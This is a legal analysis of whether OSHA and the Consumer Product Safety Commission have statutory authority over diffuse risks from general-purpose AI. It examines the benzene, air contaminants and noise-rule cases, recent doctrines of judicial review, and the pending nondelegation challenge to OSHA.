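# Can workplace and product safety agencies regulate society-wide risks from general-purpose AI?

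## What workplace and product safety statutes authorize

Two federal agencies are mainly responsible for workplace and product safety in the United States. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Department of Labor, sets and enforces workplace safety rules under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 (the OSH Act). The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) regulates most household and recreational products, mainly under the Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972 (the CPSA). Congress wrote both statutes for an economy of machines, chemicals and manufactured goods. The Congressional Research Service, in *The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 (OSH Act)* (2024), reports that the Senate committee behind an early version of the OSH Act had "chemical and physical hazards" in mind. The committee cited evidence that disabling work injuries had risen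 by a fifth in twelve years.

General-purpose AI fits this scheme awkwardly. The same model, meaning the trained system behind a chatbot or a coding agent, can draft a nurse's notes, tutor the nurse's child and help a stranger look for holes in the hospital's network. The safety statutes apply more narrowly, to workplaces, employees and consumer products. Neither clearly covers a diffuse risk, one spread across society that people face whether or not they are at work or using a particular product. The problem is sharpest for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Whether the two agencies can address such risks depends on the wording of the statutes and how courts now interpret it.

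### The OSH Act's three tools

The OSH Act addresses safety at work. Its findings, in the U.S. Code (2022), concern injuries and illnesses "arising out of work situations". Its stated purpose is safe working conditions for working people, and it applies to "employment performed in a workplace". Within that scope, the Secretary of Labor, acting through OSHA, has three tools.

OSHA's main regulatory power is to issue permanent standards. Section 652(8) defines an occupational safety and health standard as one requiring conditions or practices that are "reasonably necessary or appropriate" to make jobs and workplaces safe or healthful. The quoted wording is broad, but a rule that protected the public without making jobs or workplaces safer or more healthful would not meet the definition. To issue a standard under section 655(b), OSHA publishes a proposal, takes written comments for thirty days,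 holds a hearing if an objector requests one, and then either issues the rule or decides against it. Anyone the standard may harm has about sixty days to challenge it in a federal court of appeals, which must accept OSHA's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them.

Section 655(b)(5) sets a stricter requirement for toxic materials and harmful physical agents. Within the limits of feasibility and the best available evidence, OSHA must choose the standard that best protects every employee from "material impairment of health or functional capacity", including an employee regularly exposed to the hazard for a whole working life. Rules about ladders or software rest on the general definition alone, unless OSHA can show that the hazard is a toxic material or harmful physical agent. The Act does mention "psychological factors", but as a subject for research. Before issuing any permanent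 standard, OSHA must also find a significant risk in the workplace, a threshold the Supreme Court set in litigation over benzene.

Section 655(c) lets OSHA issue an emergency temporary standard that takes effect on publication, without prior comment. The Secretary must first determine that employees face "grave danger" from toxic or physically harmful substances or agents, or from "new hazards", and that the standard is necessary to protect them. The published text also serves as the proposal for a permanent standard, which OSHA must issue within six months. "New hazards" is probably the phrase most relevant to AI, since it isn't limited to chemicals or machines, but the provision still requires a grave danger to employees.

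The general duty clause needs no rulemaking at all. Section 654(a)(1) obliges each employer to give "each of his employees" a job and a workplace without "recognized hazards" that are killing or seriously injuring those employees, or are likely to. As the Congressional Research Service sets out the case law, the Secretary must prove four elements:

- a condition or activity in the workplace presented a hazard to an employee;
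- the employer or its industry recognized the hazard;
- the hazard caused, or was likely to cause, death or serious physical harm;
- a feasible means existed to eliminate the hazard or materially reduce it.

OSHA can cite an employer under the general duty clause before any accident has happened. But the hazard must be recognized, meaning that the employer actually knew of it or a reasonably prudent person familiar with the industry would have known. This is the requirement most likely to cause difficulty with a new technology, because a failure mode that researchers described last month may not qualify. OSHA also uses the clause only where no standard covers the hazard, and it cites one employer at a time, so the clause is poorly suited to regulating a whole industry.

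All three tools regulate employers to protect employees. An employer is anyone in a business affecting commerce who has employees, except federal, state and local governments, for which Congress made separate arrangements. Courts have extended liability on shared building sites, where a firm that creates or controls a hazard may be liable even if only another firm's workers are in danger. Whether a freelancer counts as an employee depends largely on who controls the work. But a federal court in Ohio held in 1981 that making, installing or selling machinery and chemicals does not make a company the employer of the people who work with them. Other courts have declined to hold parent companies liable for a subsidiary's violations when they did not directly control the subsidiary's employees.

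The OSH Act therefore leaves a gap when applied to AI. A company that develops a model owes duties under the Act to its own engineers, and a hospital that buys access to the model owes them to its nurses. By the reasoning about machinery, the developer probably owes the nurses nothing under the Act, and neither the developer nor the hospital owes the patients anything under it.

### The CPSA's tools

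The U.S. *Consumer Product Safety Act* (CPSA, 1972) is organized around the source of harm. Its purpose is to protect "the public against unreasonable risks of injury associated with consumer products". The public includes bystanders who never bought or touched the product, so the CPSA protects a wider group of people than the OSH Act does, but it covers a narrower range of harms and sources. "Risk of injury" means a risk of death, personal injury, or serious or frequent illness, which excludes lost money, lost privacy and unfair treatment. The source must be a consumer product, roughly an article for consumers' use at home, at school or in recreation, and software does not easily fit that definition.

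The CPSC's counterpart to a permanent workplace standard is the consumer product safety standard. It consists of performance requirements (what a product must achieve, not how to build it) and requirements for warnings or instructions. Each requirement must be reasonably necessary to prevent or reduce an unreasonable risk of injury. The CPSC must rely on an industry's voluntary standard if compliance would adequately reduce the risk and substantial compliance is likely. Before issuing its own rule, it must consider how serious the risk is, how many products the rule would cover, how much the public needs them, and how the rule would affect their usefulness, cost and availability. It must also find that the rule is in the public interest, that the benefits "bear a reasonable relationship" to the costs, and that no less burdensome requirement would adequately reduce the risk. A court may uphold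 the rule only if substantial evidence supports these findings.

Whether a risk is "unreasonable" therefore depends on what it would take to reduce it, as well as on how dangerous it is. The same chance of injury might be unreasonable in a product whose maker could fix it for a few cents and reasonable in one that could not be fixed without ruining it. Congress told the CPSC to choose the least burdensome requirement that is adequate, whereas the OSH Act's provision on toxic materials calls for the most protective standard that is feasible. Weighing a restriction's benefits against its burdens would be especially hard for a general-purpose model, because a restriction aimed at one harmful use may also limit a great many harmless ones, and the CPSC would have to count those losses.

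Under section 8, the CPSC can ban a product that presents an unreasonable risk if no feasible safety standard would adequately protect the public. It has to go through the same rulemaking and make the same kinds of findings as it would for a safety standard.

The CPSC can order a recall without first writing a rule. Section 15 covers any "substantial product hazard", which may be a breach of an existing rule or a defect that creates a substantial risk of injury to the public because of its pattern, its severity or the number of defective products sold. After offering a hearing, the CPSC can order the maker, distributor or retailer to stop distribution, warn the public, and repair, replace or refund the product. It does not have to compare costs with benefits first. The same section requires those companies to inform the CPSC immediately when they obtain information reasonably supporting the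 conclusion that a product contains a defect that could create such a hazard, or that the product creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. This is about as close as the CPSA comes to a general duty clause, since the Act imposes no free-standing obligation to sell only safe products.

The CPSC's fastest tool is a lawsuit under section 12, which lets it go to a federal district court over a product that presents an "imminent and unreasonable risk of death, serious illness, or severe personal injury". The judge can order a recall or a public warning, among other relief, and the CPSC can ask to have the goods seized. Again, the agency doesn't need a prior rule or a cost-benefit comparison, but it has to persuade a judge first.

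### Where one agency must give way to the other

Section 2080(a) of title 15 of the U.S. Code bars the CPSC from using the CPSA to regulate a risk of injury associated with a consumer product if action under the OSH Act could eliminate that risk or reduce it "to a sufficient extent". The same bar applies if action under the Atomic Energy Act or the Clean Air Act could do so.

The word "could" means that OSHA's authority can block the CPSC even if OSHA has not acted and has no plan to act. The OSH Act's own overlap provision, section 653(b)(1), is much less deferential to other agencies. OSHA loses jurisdiction over working conditions only where another federal agency actually exercises its authority over them. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2002, in a case about a drilling company, that unexercised authority is not enough.

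How much this limits the CPSC depends on who faces the risk. If a company sells the same paint stripper to contractors and homeowners, OSHA can make the contractor ventilate the room and hand out masks, but it can't protect a homeowner stripping a chair in a garage. On the natural reading, the CPSC therefore keeps authority over the risk at home. Authority over a chatbot that people use both at work and at home should be divided the same way. However, Congress did not say how to measure "sufficient", so a company that wanted to avoid both regulators could argue to each that the other had authority.

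### How a court tests an agency's claim of power

A company that objects to a safety rule can ask a court whether the agency had the power to issue it. The court starts with the words of the statute and, since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), must interpret them independently. In that case, the U.S. Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, a decision under which courts had for forty years deferred to an agency's permissible reading of an ambiguous statute, even where the judges would have read it differently. Six justices held that the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the general statute on how agencies act and how courts review them, requires courts to use their own judgment because it directs them to decide "all relevant questions of law". Courts may still find an agency's view persuasive, particularly if the agency formed it when the statute was new and has kept to it since,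 but they are not bound by it.

Novel uses of old statutes do badly under that approach. An OSHA interpretation first issued in the 2020s to address AI would not have a long or consistent history. The Regulatory Review's *The End of the Chevron Era* (2024) identifies the ruling's most important premise as the idea that every statute has a single best meaning. If that is right, the question of whether a particular AI harm counts as a workplace hazard has one correct answer, and a new administration cannot change it.

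Congress can still give an agency discretion, and the Court listed "appropriate" and "reasonable" among the words that leave such flexibility. The OSH Act's "reasonably necessary or appropriate" and the CPSA's "unreasonable risk" look like language of that sort. Under such language, a judge determines the limits of the delegated power and checks that the agency reasoned properly within them. OSHA would probably get some latitude over how strict a control to require, but very little over whether the danger belongs to employment. The Court's example of an express delegation is a statute under which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission defines "substantial safety hazard" by regulation, but Congress did not delegate the definition of "hazard" to OSHA.

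The major questions doctrine may also limit the largest claims of authority. Under it, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress, not just ambiguous wording, to exercise powers of vast economic and political significance. Judges consider the breadth of the power, its economic and political stakes, and whether an agency has used the statute that way before. The Supreme Court used similar reasoning in 2022 when it blocked OSHA's COVID-19 vaccine-or-test rule.

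The current strength of the major questions doctrine is uncertain. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court held 6–3 that the president's emergency power to "regulate" importation does not include the power to impose tariffs. Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett relied on the doctrine and said it has no exception for emergency statutes. If a majority adopted that view, it would matter for emergency temporary standards. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson reached the same result through ordinary statutory interpretation and thought the doctrine unnecessary.

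The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) concludes that the doctrine now "appears more tenuous". That is a fair description of the tariff case, in which only three justices relied on the doctrine. But there may still be a majority for applying it to OSHA. Justices Thomas and Alito, who dissented in the tariff case, joined Justice Gorsuch's 2022 opinion applying the doctrine to OSHA, and Roberts and Barrett would bring the total to five. An ambitious rule could also fail without the doctrine. All six justices in the tariff majority also used the "neighboring words" in the statute to limit the meaning of "regulate", and courts could use the same method to limit "new hazards" in the OSH Act to things resembling the toxic substances named beside it.

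Under the nondelegation doctrine, the Constitution forbids Congress to give an agency lawmaking power without an "intelligible principle" to guide it. The Congressional Research Service calls this test, which dates from 1928, fairly lenient, and the Supreme Court has found violations only twice, both times in 1935. The federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit rejected a nondelegation challenge to the OSH Act in *Allstates Refractory Contractors v. Su* (2023), and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case the next year. But the appeals court upheld the Act partly because it "significantly limits OSHA's discretion". If OSHA argued that "appropriate" lets it regulate any danger that happens to reach a worker, it would be arguing against some of the limits the court relied on to uphold the Act.

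### Three meanings of "diffuse"

People who call a risk diffuse may mean quite different things, and the legal difficulty changes with the meaning.

- The hazard also exists outside work. Nothing in the OSH Act rules this out. People catch HIV and hepatitis B in many ways that have nothing to do with a job, yet in 1991 Congress itself ordered OSHA to finish a standard on occupational exposure to both viruses.
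- The hazard is no worse at work than elsewhere. When smoke from a distant wildfire settles over a city, a clerk may breathe the same air at the desk, on the bus and at home, and the job adds nothing to the danger. This comes closest to what the Supreme Court in 2022 called a universal risk, and OSHA's claim to act is weakest here.
- An employer or maker creates the hazard for strangers, people who neither work for it nor use its products. A chemical plant that might explode endangers the houses across the road. In 1990 Congress told OSHA to write a standard against accidental chemical releases, but it described the aim as protecting employees; the neighbors benefit because the same precautions keep the plant from exploding. The CPSA can protect strangers directly, provided that a consumer product is the source of the danger.

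One event can be diffuse in more than one of these ways. If attackers used an AI model to shut down a regional power grid, most office workers would be in no more danger than people at home, and the company that built the model would have helped endanger people it had no dealings with. But lineworkers repairing the damage would face risks that their job had made worse, so OSHA would have a much stronger legal basis for protecting them.

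## Benzene: how large a risk must be before OSHA may act

Benzene is a hazardous solvent and an ingredient of gasoline. In the 1970s everyone in the United States breathed some of it, at concentrations from a few parts per billion to half a part per million, and over a million workers breathed more of it on the job. When OSHA tried to reduce the workers' exposure in 1978, industry groups sued. The case reached the Supreme Court, whose decision established the significant-risk test that has governed permanent OSHA standards ever since.

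### OSHA's argument for a lower limit

From 1971 OSHA allowed workplace air to contain an average of 10 parts per million (ppm) of benzene over an eight-hour day. In 1977 the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, OSHA's research arm, reported at least five times the expected rate of leukemia among people who had worked with benzene at two Ohio factories in the 1940s. OSHA issued an emergency temporary standard of 1 ppm, but a federal appeals court stopped it from taking effect. In February 1978 OSHA issued much the same rule as a permanent standard.

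Nobody knew how much benzene the Ohio workers had breathed, and OSHA conceded that the study did not show leukemia below 25 ppm. It had to get from high exposures to low ones by argument. Justice Stevens, in *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), traced the steps:

1. Benzene causes leukemia in humans.
2. Industry had not proved that any level of exposure was safe.
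3. Without such proof, OSHA's policy on carcinogens was to assume that every exposure carried some risk.
4. The OSH Act's provision on toxic materials therefore required the lowest limit that industry could feasibly meet, which OSHA put at 1 ppm.

On this reasoning, it did not matter whether anyone had ever fallen ill at 10 ppm, and OSHA did not ask for comments on that point. Only one study, by Dow Chemical, offered any evidence of extra leukemia at such low levels. It found three leukemia deaths among 594 workers, compared with an expected 0.2, and the three men had apparently never breathed more than 9 ppm. Dow's researchers did not regard this as proof, because the three had probably been exposed to other carcinogens in earlier jobs and there were no leukemia deaths among workers with much heavier benzene exposure.

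OSHA estimated that employers would have to spend about $266 million on equipment, around $200 million on first-year operations and $34 million a year after that. About 35,000 workers would breathe less benzene as a result. In the refineries that produced benzene, the initial cost came to $82,000 for each of 300 workers. In dissent, Justice Marshall called these per-worker figures misleading, because most of the spending would happen once and would also protect people hired later.

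### "Safe" does not mean risk-free

Five of the nine justices voted against the standard, but for different reasons. Stevens wrote for himself and two others, Justice Powell joined most of that opinion, and Justice Rehnquist thought the statute unconstitutional. Stevens's opinion is therefore a plurality opinion, meaning that it had more support than any other on the winning side but not a majority. Lower courts have still treated its central test as law.

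Stevens began with the general definition of a standard, which requires a rule to be "reasonably necessary or appropriate" to provide safe employment. He reasoned that OSHA must therefore find that a workplace is not already safe. A workplace can be safe without being free of all risk. People drive cars and breathe city air every day, and few would call either unsafe. So before OSHA issues any permanent standard, whether for chemicals or ladders, it must find that workers face a significant risk of material harm and that a change in practices can eliminate or reduce it. OSHA has the burden of showing that such a risk is more likely than not. The duty to choose the most protective feasible limit for a toxic material applies only after OSHA has made these findings.

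Stevens took two of OSHA's own choices as admissions that the Act does not call for regulating insignificant risks. OSHA had chosen a limit of 1 ppm partly so that employers would not have to remove benzene that barely exceeded the background level in ordinary air. It had also excused workplaces below 0.5 ppm from monitoring and medical examinations, although on its own theory some workers there were at risk.

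The test concerns the size of a risk, and nothing in the opinion suggests that benzene in city air weakened OSHA's authority over benzene in refineries. Stevens did describe the question about leukemia as whether workers faced "a risk greater than that borne by the general population", but he said this in describing the evidence and did not make it a legal requirement. The phrase fits how researchers measure occupational disease. They count cases above the expected number, so a danger that was just as bad at home would add no cases to the count.

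In the 1970 debates, Senator Dominick complained that an early draft of the toxic-materials provision could require employers to protect workers from mosquitoes in Florida, or a bus conductor from street pollution and traffic accidents. Congress responded by limiting the provision to toxic materials and harmful physical agents, and to "material" impairments of health. Stevens cited the episode to show that Congress did not want absolute safety. It does not show that Congress thought street hazards lay outside OSHA's power, and a conductor who spends all day in traffic faces more of them than most people do.

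### One in a thousand, over 45 years

Stevens illustrated significance with two examples. If a person had a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water, the risk "clearly could not be considered significant". If regularly inhaling gasoline vapors containing 2% benzene had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being fatal, a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant and act to reduce it. Stevens left OSHA to choose a threshold between these figures, which differ by a factor of a million. He said the requirement was not a "mathematical straitjacket" and accepted that calling a given level of risk significant is largely a policy judgment.

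OSHA measures the one-in-a-thousand risk over a whole working life, the period set by the toxic-materials provision. By convention, the agency counts this as 45 years. It estimates how many extra deaths or serious illnesses would occur among 1,000 workers exposed at the existing limit for that long, and it has generally treated one or more as clearly significant. If spread evenly over the 45 years, a risk of one death per 1,000 workers would be about one death a year for every 45,000 workers.

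In the benzene case, an industry witness estimated that current exposures would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. Over 45 years that makes 15 deaths, or one for every 2,000 workers, which is half of OSHA's later benchmark but within the range that Stevens left open. The witness called his estimate only "slightly better than a guess". Among other things, he had assumed that the Ohio workers breathed around 100 ppm, and if they had breathed much less, benzene was more dangerous than he calculated. OSHA had good grounds for rejecting his figure, but according to Stevens it was wrong to add that it had to choose the most protective limit in any event.

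The plurality did not require scientific certainty. OSHA may rely on the best available evidence and use assumptions that err on the side of overprotection, as long as a body of reputable scientific thought supports them. It can also require monitoring and medical tests at exposures below the limit, and tighten the limit if the results are worse than it expected. Justice Powell would also have let OSHA find a significant risk from the weight of expert opinion where no known method gives a reasonable estimate. The four dissenters agreed that OSHA could regulate risks it was unable to quantify, so five justices supported that view. This is important for any new hazard that has no accident record.

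Powell would also have required a reasonable relationship between a standard's costs and its benefits, a question the plurality left open. A year later the Supreme Court, in *American Textile Manufacturers Institute v. Donovan* (1981), upheld a cotton dust standard without requiring OSHA to compare costs and benefits. OSHA must therefore find a significant risk before it regulates a toxic material, but can then set a standard as strict as is feasible. In 1987 OSHA reissued the 1 ppm limit for benzene, this time with estimates of the risk.

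### The dissent

Justice Marshall, joined by Justices Brennan, White and Blackmun, thought Stevens had made up the threshold. Congress often puts "reasonably necessary or appropriate" into regulatory statutes, and courts had always taken the phrase to mean that a rule must bear a reasonable relation to the statute's purposes. A more specific provision told OSHA to ensure, as far as feasible, that "no employee" would suffer material harm from toxic substances. Marshall argued that the vague definition containing that phrase should not override this instruction. He also pointed out that the definition was already in the bill when senators complained that the bill demanded a risk-free world, and that none of them suggested the definition solved the problem.

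Stevens replied that the specific provision still had a function. In his view, OSHA must first find that a risk is significant, much as it must find that a substance is toxic, and the provision then determines how strictly OSHA must regulate. His reading is coherent, but Marshall probably had the better argument on the text and history.

Marshall's practical objection was that the evidence would take too long to arrive. Leukemia can take from two to more than twenty years to appear after exposure to benzene, and the delay grows as the dose falls. Employers had kept poor records, and the 10 ppm limit was itself recent, so direct evidence about exposures between 1 and 10 ppm would not exist for many years. If OSHA had to wait for it, workers would bear the risk in the meantime. Marshall recognized that the plurality might allow a very rough estimate, and that OSHA could then adopt the same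 limit with a better explanation, as it did in 1987. He also predicted that the significant-risk approach would "eventually be abandoned", but it is still in force 46 years later.

### One rule for 428 substances

Findings of this kind take a long time to make. By 1988 OSHA had issued only 24 health standards for individual substances, and it estimated that it would need decades at this pace to review the chemicals already in use. In January 1989 it tried to catch up by issuing a single Air Contaminants Standard for 428 substances. The standard lowered 212 existing limits, set 164 new ones and left nearly all the rest unchanged. OSHA chose substances for which a professional body, the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists, recommended a new or stricter limit.

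Industry groups and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, both sued. The industry groups argued that OSHA had relied on generic findings and given people too little time to comment. The AFL-CIO argued that the limits were systematically too weak, and objected that employers had four years to adopt controls that OSHA itself said were already available.

In July 1992 the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit vacated the whole standard, which it called "an amalgamation of 428 unrelated substance exposure limits". According to the opinion, which appears in Justia's *American Federation of Labor and Congress of Industrial Organizations*, OSHA may deal with many substances in one rulemaking but must support each limit with substantial evidence and an adequate explanation, as if that limit were a separate rule. For each substance, OSHA had to decide which health effects were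 material, at least estimate the risk, and explain clearly why that risk was significant. The Environmental Law Reporter's *AFL-CIO v. Occupational Safety and Health Administration* (1992) reports that the court found the record did not contain substantial evidence for the standard.

The court delayed its order while the government considered an appeal (OSHA 1993). OSHA then returned to the older limits, most of which dated from 1971. Because the court threw out the entire standard, workers presumably lost some protections that could have survived if judged individually on their evidence. The court's demand for "at least an estimate" is also hard to reconcile with the view of the five justices in 1980 who would have let OSHA act where no reasonable estimate was possible.

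What OSHA must show to justify a rule that combines unlike hazards depends largely on what the hazards have in common. The Eleventh Circuit contrasted the 428 limits with rules it considered truly generic, such as OSHA's hazard communication standard. Under that standard, all employers have the same duty to tell workers about dangerous chemicals, whichever chemicals are in the workplace. An OSHA rule on "AI at work" that set separate technical limits for warehouse robots and for software that advises nurses would need separate findings for each. A single duty to warn workers about systems that could injure them would look more like hazard communication, although OSHA would still have to show a significant risk. OSHA's freedom to combine hazards in one rule is also not entirely secure, because the court granted it partly out of *Chevron* deference, which the Supreme Court has since abolished.

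### A narrow reading to save the statute

Stevens also had a constitutional reason for his test. Under the government's reading of the law, once OSHA proved that a substance caused cancer at some dose, it could have imposed any cost short of ruining an industry, however small the danger at ordinary doses. Government researchers had listed 2,415 potential workplace carcinogens, so this power might amount to a "sweeping delegation of legislative power" of the kind the Supreme Court struck down in 1935. Stevens preferred an interpretation that avoided the problem. Powell joined the rest of this reasoning but took no position on the constitutional point.

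Rehnquist thought the Court could not avoid the problem. In his view, Congress had to choose between weighing statistical lives against industry's resources and putting lives above everything except massive economic disruption. It avoided the choice by writing "to the extent feasible", which he called a "legislative mirage" because every senator could see what he wanted in it. Rehnquist would have struck down the toxic-materials provision for substances with no known or achievable safe level. Marshall answered that "feasible" simply means achievable, so Congress had made its choice and OSHA had followed it.

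Recent challenges instead target OSHA's power to issue ordinary safety standards, for which the main statutory test is "reasonably necessary or appropriate." A rule about AI would probably depend on the same power. Judge Nalbandian dissented when the Sixth Circuit upheld that power in *Allstates*, and Justice Thomas dissented when the Supreme Court declined review in 2024. The Court's refusal did not decide the merits, and Justice Gorsuch had already raised the nondelegation issue in his 2022 opinion on OSHA's COVID-19 rule.

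The next challenge came in December 2025, when two trade associations for fruit and vegetable companies sued OSHA in federal court in Amarillo, Texas. Texas International Produce Association's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025) contests the delegation of power to OSHA rather than any particular rule. According to Bloomberg Law's *Texas Produce Companies Challenge Work Safety Agency's Oversight* (2025), the plaintiffs asked the court to stop OSHA from issuing or enforcing any of its safety standards.

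By May 2026, both sides had agreed to move the case to McAllen, in the Southern District of Texas, and each had asked for summary judgment, a decision without a trial. The case appears to be still undecided as of December 2026. The court may never decide the constitutional question, because OSHA also argues that the growers have not suffered a sufficient injury, filed too late and chose the wrong court. A federal trial court in Ohio rejected that last argument in *Allstates*.

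### Is "reasonably necessary or appropriate" a limit?

The growers' strongest evidence is OSHA's rule requiring farm employers to train tractor drivers every year on nine topics. Texas International Produce Association's *Plaintiffs' Omnibus Brief in Response to Defendants' Motions* (2026) argues that the statute would equally have allowed fifteen topics, monthly training, or a ban on drivers over 55. OSHA could probably also repeal the rule. The growers say that if one phrase permits all of these, Congress has decided nothing. They quote Nalbandian's description of OSHA's power as "virtually unfettered", and Thomas's suggestion that the Act may be the broadest delegation to an agency in the U.S. Code. They also cite the law professor Cass Sunstein, who wrote in 2008 that no other federal regulatory statute gives officials so much discretion over so broad an area.

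OSHA's *Defendants' Brief in Support of Their Motion to Dismiss or Transfer* (2026) lists eight limits on the agency's authority, starting with significant risk. The growers say the others include economic and technological feasibility, the requirement that a standard be occupational, and court review for substantial evidence. They call all eight illusory, arguing that deciding what is "significant" takes the same sort of legislative judgment as deciding what is "appropriate", and that every agency needs evidence.

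Judges used the test to reject OSHA's benzene standard and then to throw out 428 exposure limits at once, which counts against the growers' claim that it is meaningless. Most of the imagined tractor rules also vary only in detail and strictness. OSHA would have to show that the tractors posed a significant risk before it adopted any new requirement, and none of the examples goes beyond the safety of people at work. The growers do have a point about what happens once OSHA has shown a significant risk. The test does little to determine how much safety OSHA should then require, and the Act's instruction about "no employee", which Marshall thought so definite, does not cover ordinary safety hazards. The 1980 plurality has already read the Act more narrowly than the growers, who insist that its only plausible meaning is an unlimited one. Four justices dissented from the plurality's reading because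 it limited OSHA so much.

The Supreme Court's decision in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) makes the growers' task harder. Six justices upheld the system by which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) collects money from telecommunications companies to subsidize phone and internet service, and kept the lenient "intelligible principle" test. Texas International Produce Association accepts that the test survived, but argues that Congress gave the FCC detailed guidance and firm boundaries that OSHA lacks, and that an agency with wider powers needs clearer instructions. That distinction is plausible, since OSHA's standards reach nearly every private employer. But a trial judge has to apply the existing test, and the growers say that if OSHA passes it, the Supreme Court should revisit the test.

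An appeal would go to the Fifth Circuit. The Supreme Court had just reversed that court's ruling against the communications program. The Fifth Circuit has recently taken a narrow view of OSHA's powers. National Law Review's *Fifth Circuit Vacates OSHA Rule Requiring Employers to Record Work-Related Mental Illnesses* (2026) describes a July decision that "illnesses" in the Act's record-keeping provision means only physical illnesses. The case was not about safety standards, but the judges relied partly on the Act's general concern with accidents, toxic materials and physical conditions. If they read the standard-setting power the same way, it would be easier to defend as constitutional, but OSHA would be less able to use it against psychological or other non-physical harms.

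A win for the growers would at first have a limited effect, because they seek an injunction only for themselves and their members, although they also want the standard-setting provision declared unconstitutional. Other employers would surely bring the same claim. Morgan Lewis' *In OSH Act Constitutionality Challenge, Texas Produce Groups Try Their Luck* (2025) predicts that if the Fifth Circuit agreed with the growers, the Supreme Court would almost certainly have to resolve the conflict with the Sixth Circuit. The general duty clause would probably survive even if the growers won completely, because Congress imposed that duty on employers directly.

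## Noise: a hazard found both at work and outside it

Loud noise can damage a person's hearing in a factory, at a rifle range or on a motorcycle, and a hearing test may not show which one caused the damage. In 1983 OSHA required employers to protect workers who were losing their hearing, even without proof that work was the cause. The Forging Industry Association, a metalworking trade group, argued that OSHA was regulating what employees did in their free time. A three-judge panel of the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit agreed in 1984, but the full court upheld the rule in 1985.

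### What the rule required

Since 1971 OSHA had limited noise at work to an average of 90 decibels over an eight-hour day. Under its formula, each extra 5 decibels halves the permitted time, so four hours at 95 decibels count the same as eight hours at 90. Studies then showed that many workers lost hearing below the limit. OSHA considered lowering it to 85 decibels, and while it gathered more evidence it issued the 1983 rule, called the hearing conservation amendment, as an interim measure. The amendment kept the 90-decibel limit but added an "action level" of 85 decibels, again averaged over eight hours. The Fourth Circuit's *Forging Industry Association v. Secretary of Labor* (1985) describes the main duties:

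1. The employer measures the noise, identifies the employees who work at or above the action level, and tells them the results.
2. Those employees receive a baseline hearing test, another test at least once a year, training, and free earplugs or earmuffs.
3. If a later test shows an average loss of 10 decibels in either ear since the baseline, the employer must fit the employee with hearing protectors and make sure that he or she wears them.

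OSHA meant the 10-decibel loss as an early warning. It counted hearing as materially impaired only at an average loss of 25 decibels, by which time the damage is irreversible.

An employer's duties to measure noise, test hearing and train employees depended on how loud the workplace was. The follow-up duties applied when an employee had lost hearing, unless a physician determined that noise at work had neither caused nor aggravated the loss.

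### The panel's objection

In *Forging Industry Association v. Secretary of Labor* (1984), two of the three Fourth Circuit judges thought this went beyond OSHA's authority. Judge Chapman, who wrote the opinion, pointed to the OSH Act's references to "working conditions" and "places of employment". Drinking, recreation and defective consumer products can also harm an employee's health. If the Act covered hazards outside the workplace, he reasoned, OSHA would control matters that other agencies, including the CPSC and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), already regulated.

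The 10-decibel trigger was the main problem. Airplanes, hunting rifles and loud music can be as damaging as noise at work, and OSHA had said during the rulemaking that an employer's duties were the same "whether or not" the hearing loss was work-related. The government pointed to the physician exception. Chapman gave it little weight because OSHA had dropped an earlier requirement to determine the cause of each loss, after commenters explained that even specialists sometimes find the cause very hard to identify. He concluded that an employer might have to act simply because its workers chose to hunt, listen to loud music or ride motorcycles.

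That conclusion exaggerated the rule's reach. An employer with a quiet office had no duties under the amendment, even if its staff were exposed to loud noise outside work, because only employees at or above the action level had to have hearing tests. The panel also threw out the whole amendment, including the duty to measure noise, which did not depend on whether anyone had hearing loss. OSHA stopped enforcing the amendment in December 1984 and resumed the following April, after the full court agreed to rehear the case.

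### A formula from farm housing

The panel took its legal test from the Eleventh Circuit's *Frank Diehl Farms v. Secretary of Labor* (1983). Four vegetable growers in Florida offered seasonal workers places in trailers, barracks and houses, free or for $10 a season. Nobody had to live there, and some workers chose not to. OSHA had long applied its labor-camp rules only where workers had to live in the housing as a condition of employment. In 1979 it extended them to any housing "directly related to employment" and then cited the growers.

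The Eleventh Circuit rejected the extension by two votes to one. It held that OSHA may extend the Act's coverage to a new area only if three things are true:

- the conditions it regulates are fairly considered working conditions;
- the hazards it aims to remedy are occupational;
- the injuries it aims to avoid are work-related.

Housing qualifies if company policy or practical necessity forces workers to live in it, for example because there is nowhere else within reach. Judge Johnson, in dissent, thought that voluntary housing qualified too. He considered the camps part of the "work situation" because the growers depended on migrant workers and supplied the camps to secure their labor. The majority's test is still in use, and OSHA's *Field Operations Manual* cites the case when it defines the housing that the labor-camp rules cover.

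The formula does not require a hazard to be unique to work. A fire in a bunkhouse where workers must live is much like a fire in any other building, and the Eleventh Circuit accepted that housing hazards differ "in kind and quality" from most occupational hazards. Housing hazards become occupational because the job forces the worker to face them.

The Fourth Circuit panel applied the formula more strictly, as if the hearing loss that triggered an employer's duties had to come from work. But the formula concerns the injuries "to be avoided". Under the noise rule, the 10-decibel loss has already happened, possibly from riding a motorcycle. OSHA wanted to avoid the further loss that noise at work would cause, and that loss is work-related on any reading.

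### Why the full court upheld the rule

Eight judges reheard the case. Judge Sprouse, who had dissented from the panel's decision, wrote for the court and reused much of his dissent. The decision includes no vote count or dissenting opinion, although Chapman was one of the eight.

Sprouse agreed that OSHA may deal only with conditions in the workplace. But OSHA had regulated sustained noise of 85 decibels or more, and he found it "hard to imagine" noise of that intensity for eight hours a day outside work. Age and loud music might add to a worker's hearing loss, but he thought this "scant reason" to call the main risk non-occupational. He compared noise to fumes, which should not go unregulated at work just because city air may have damaged a worker's lungs before the shift begins.

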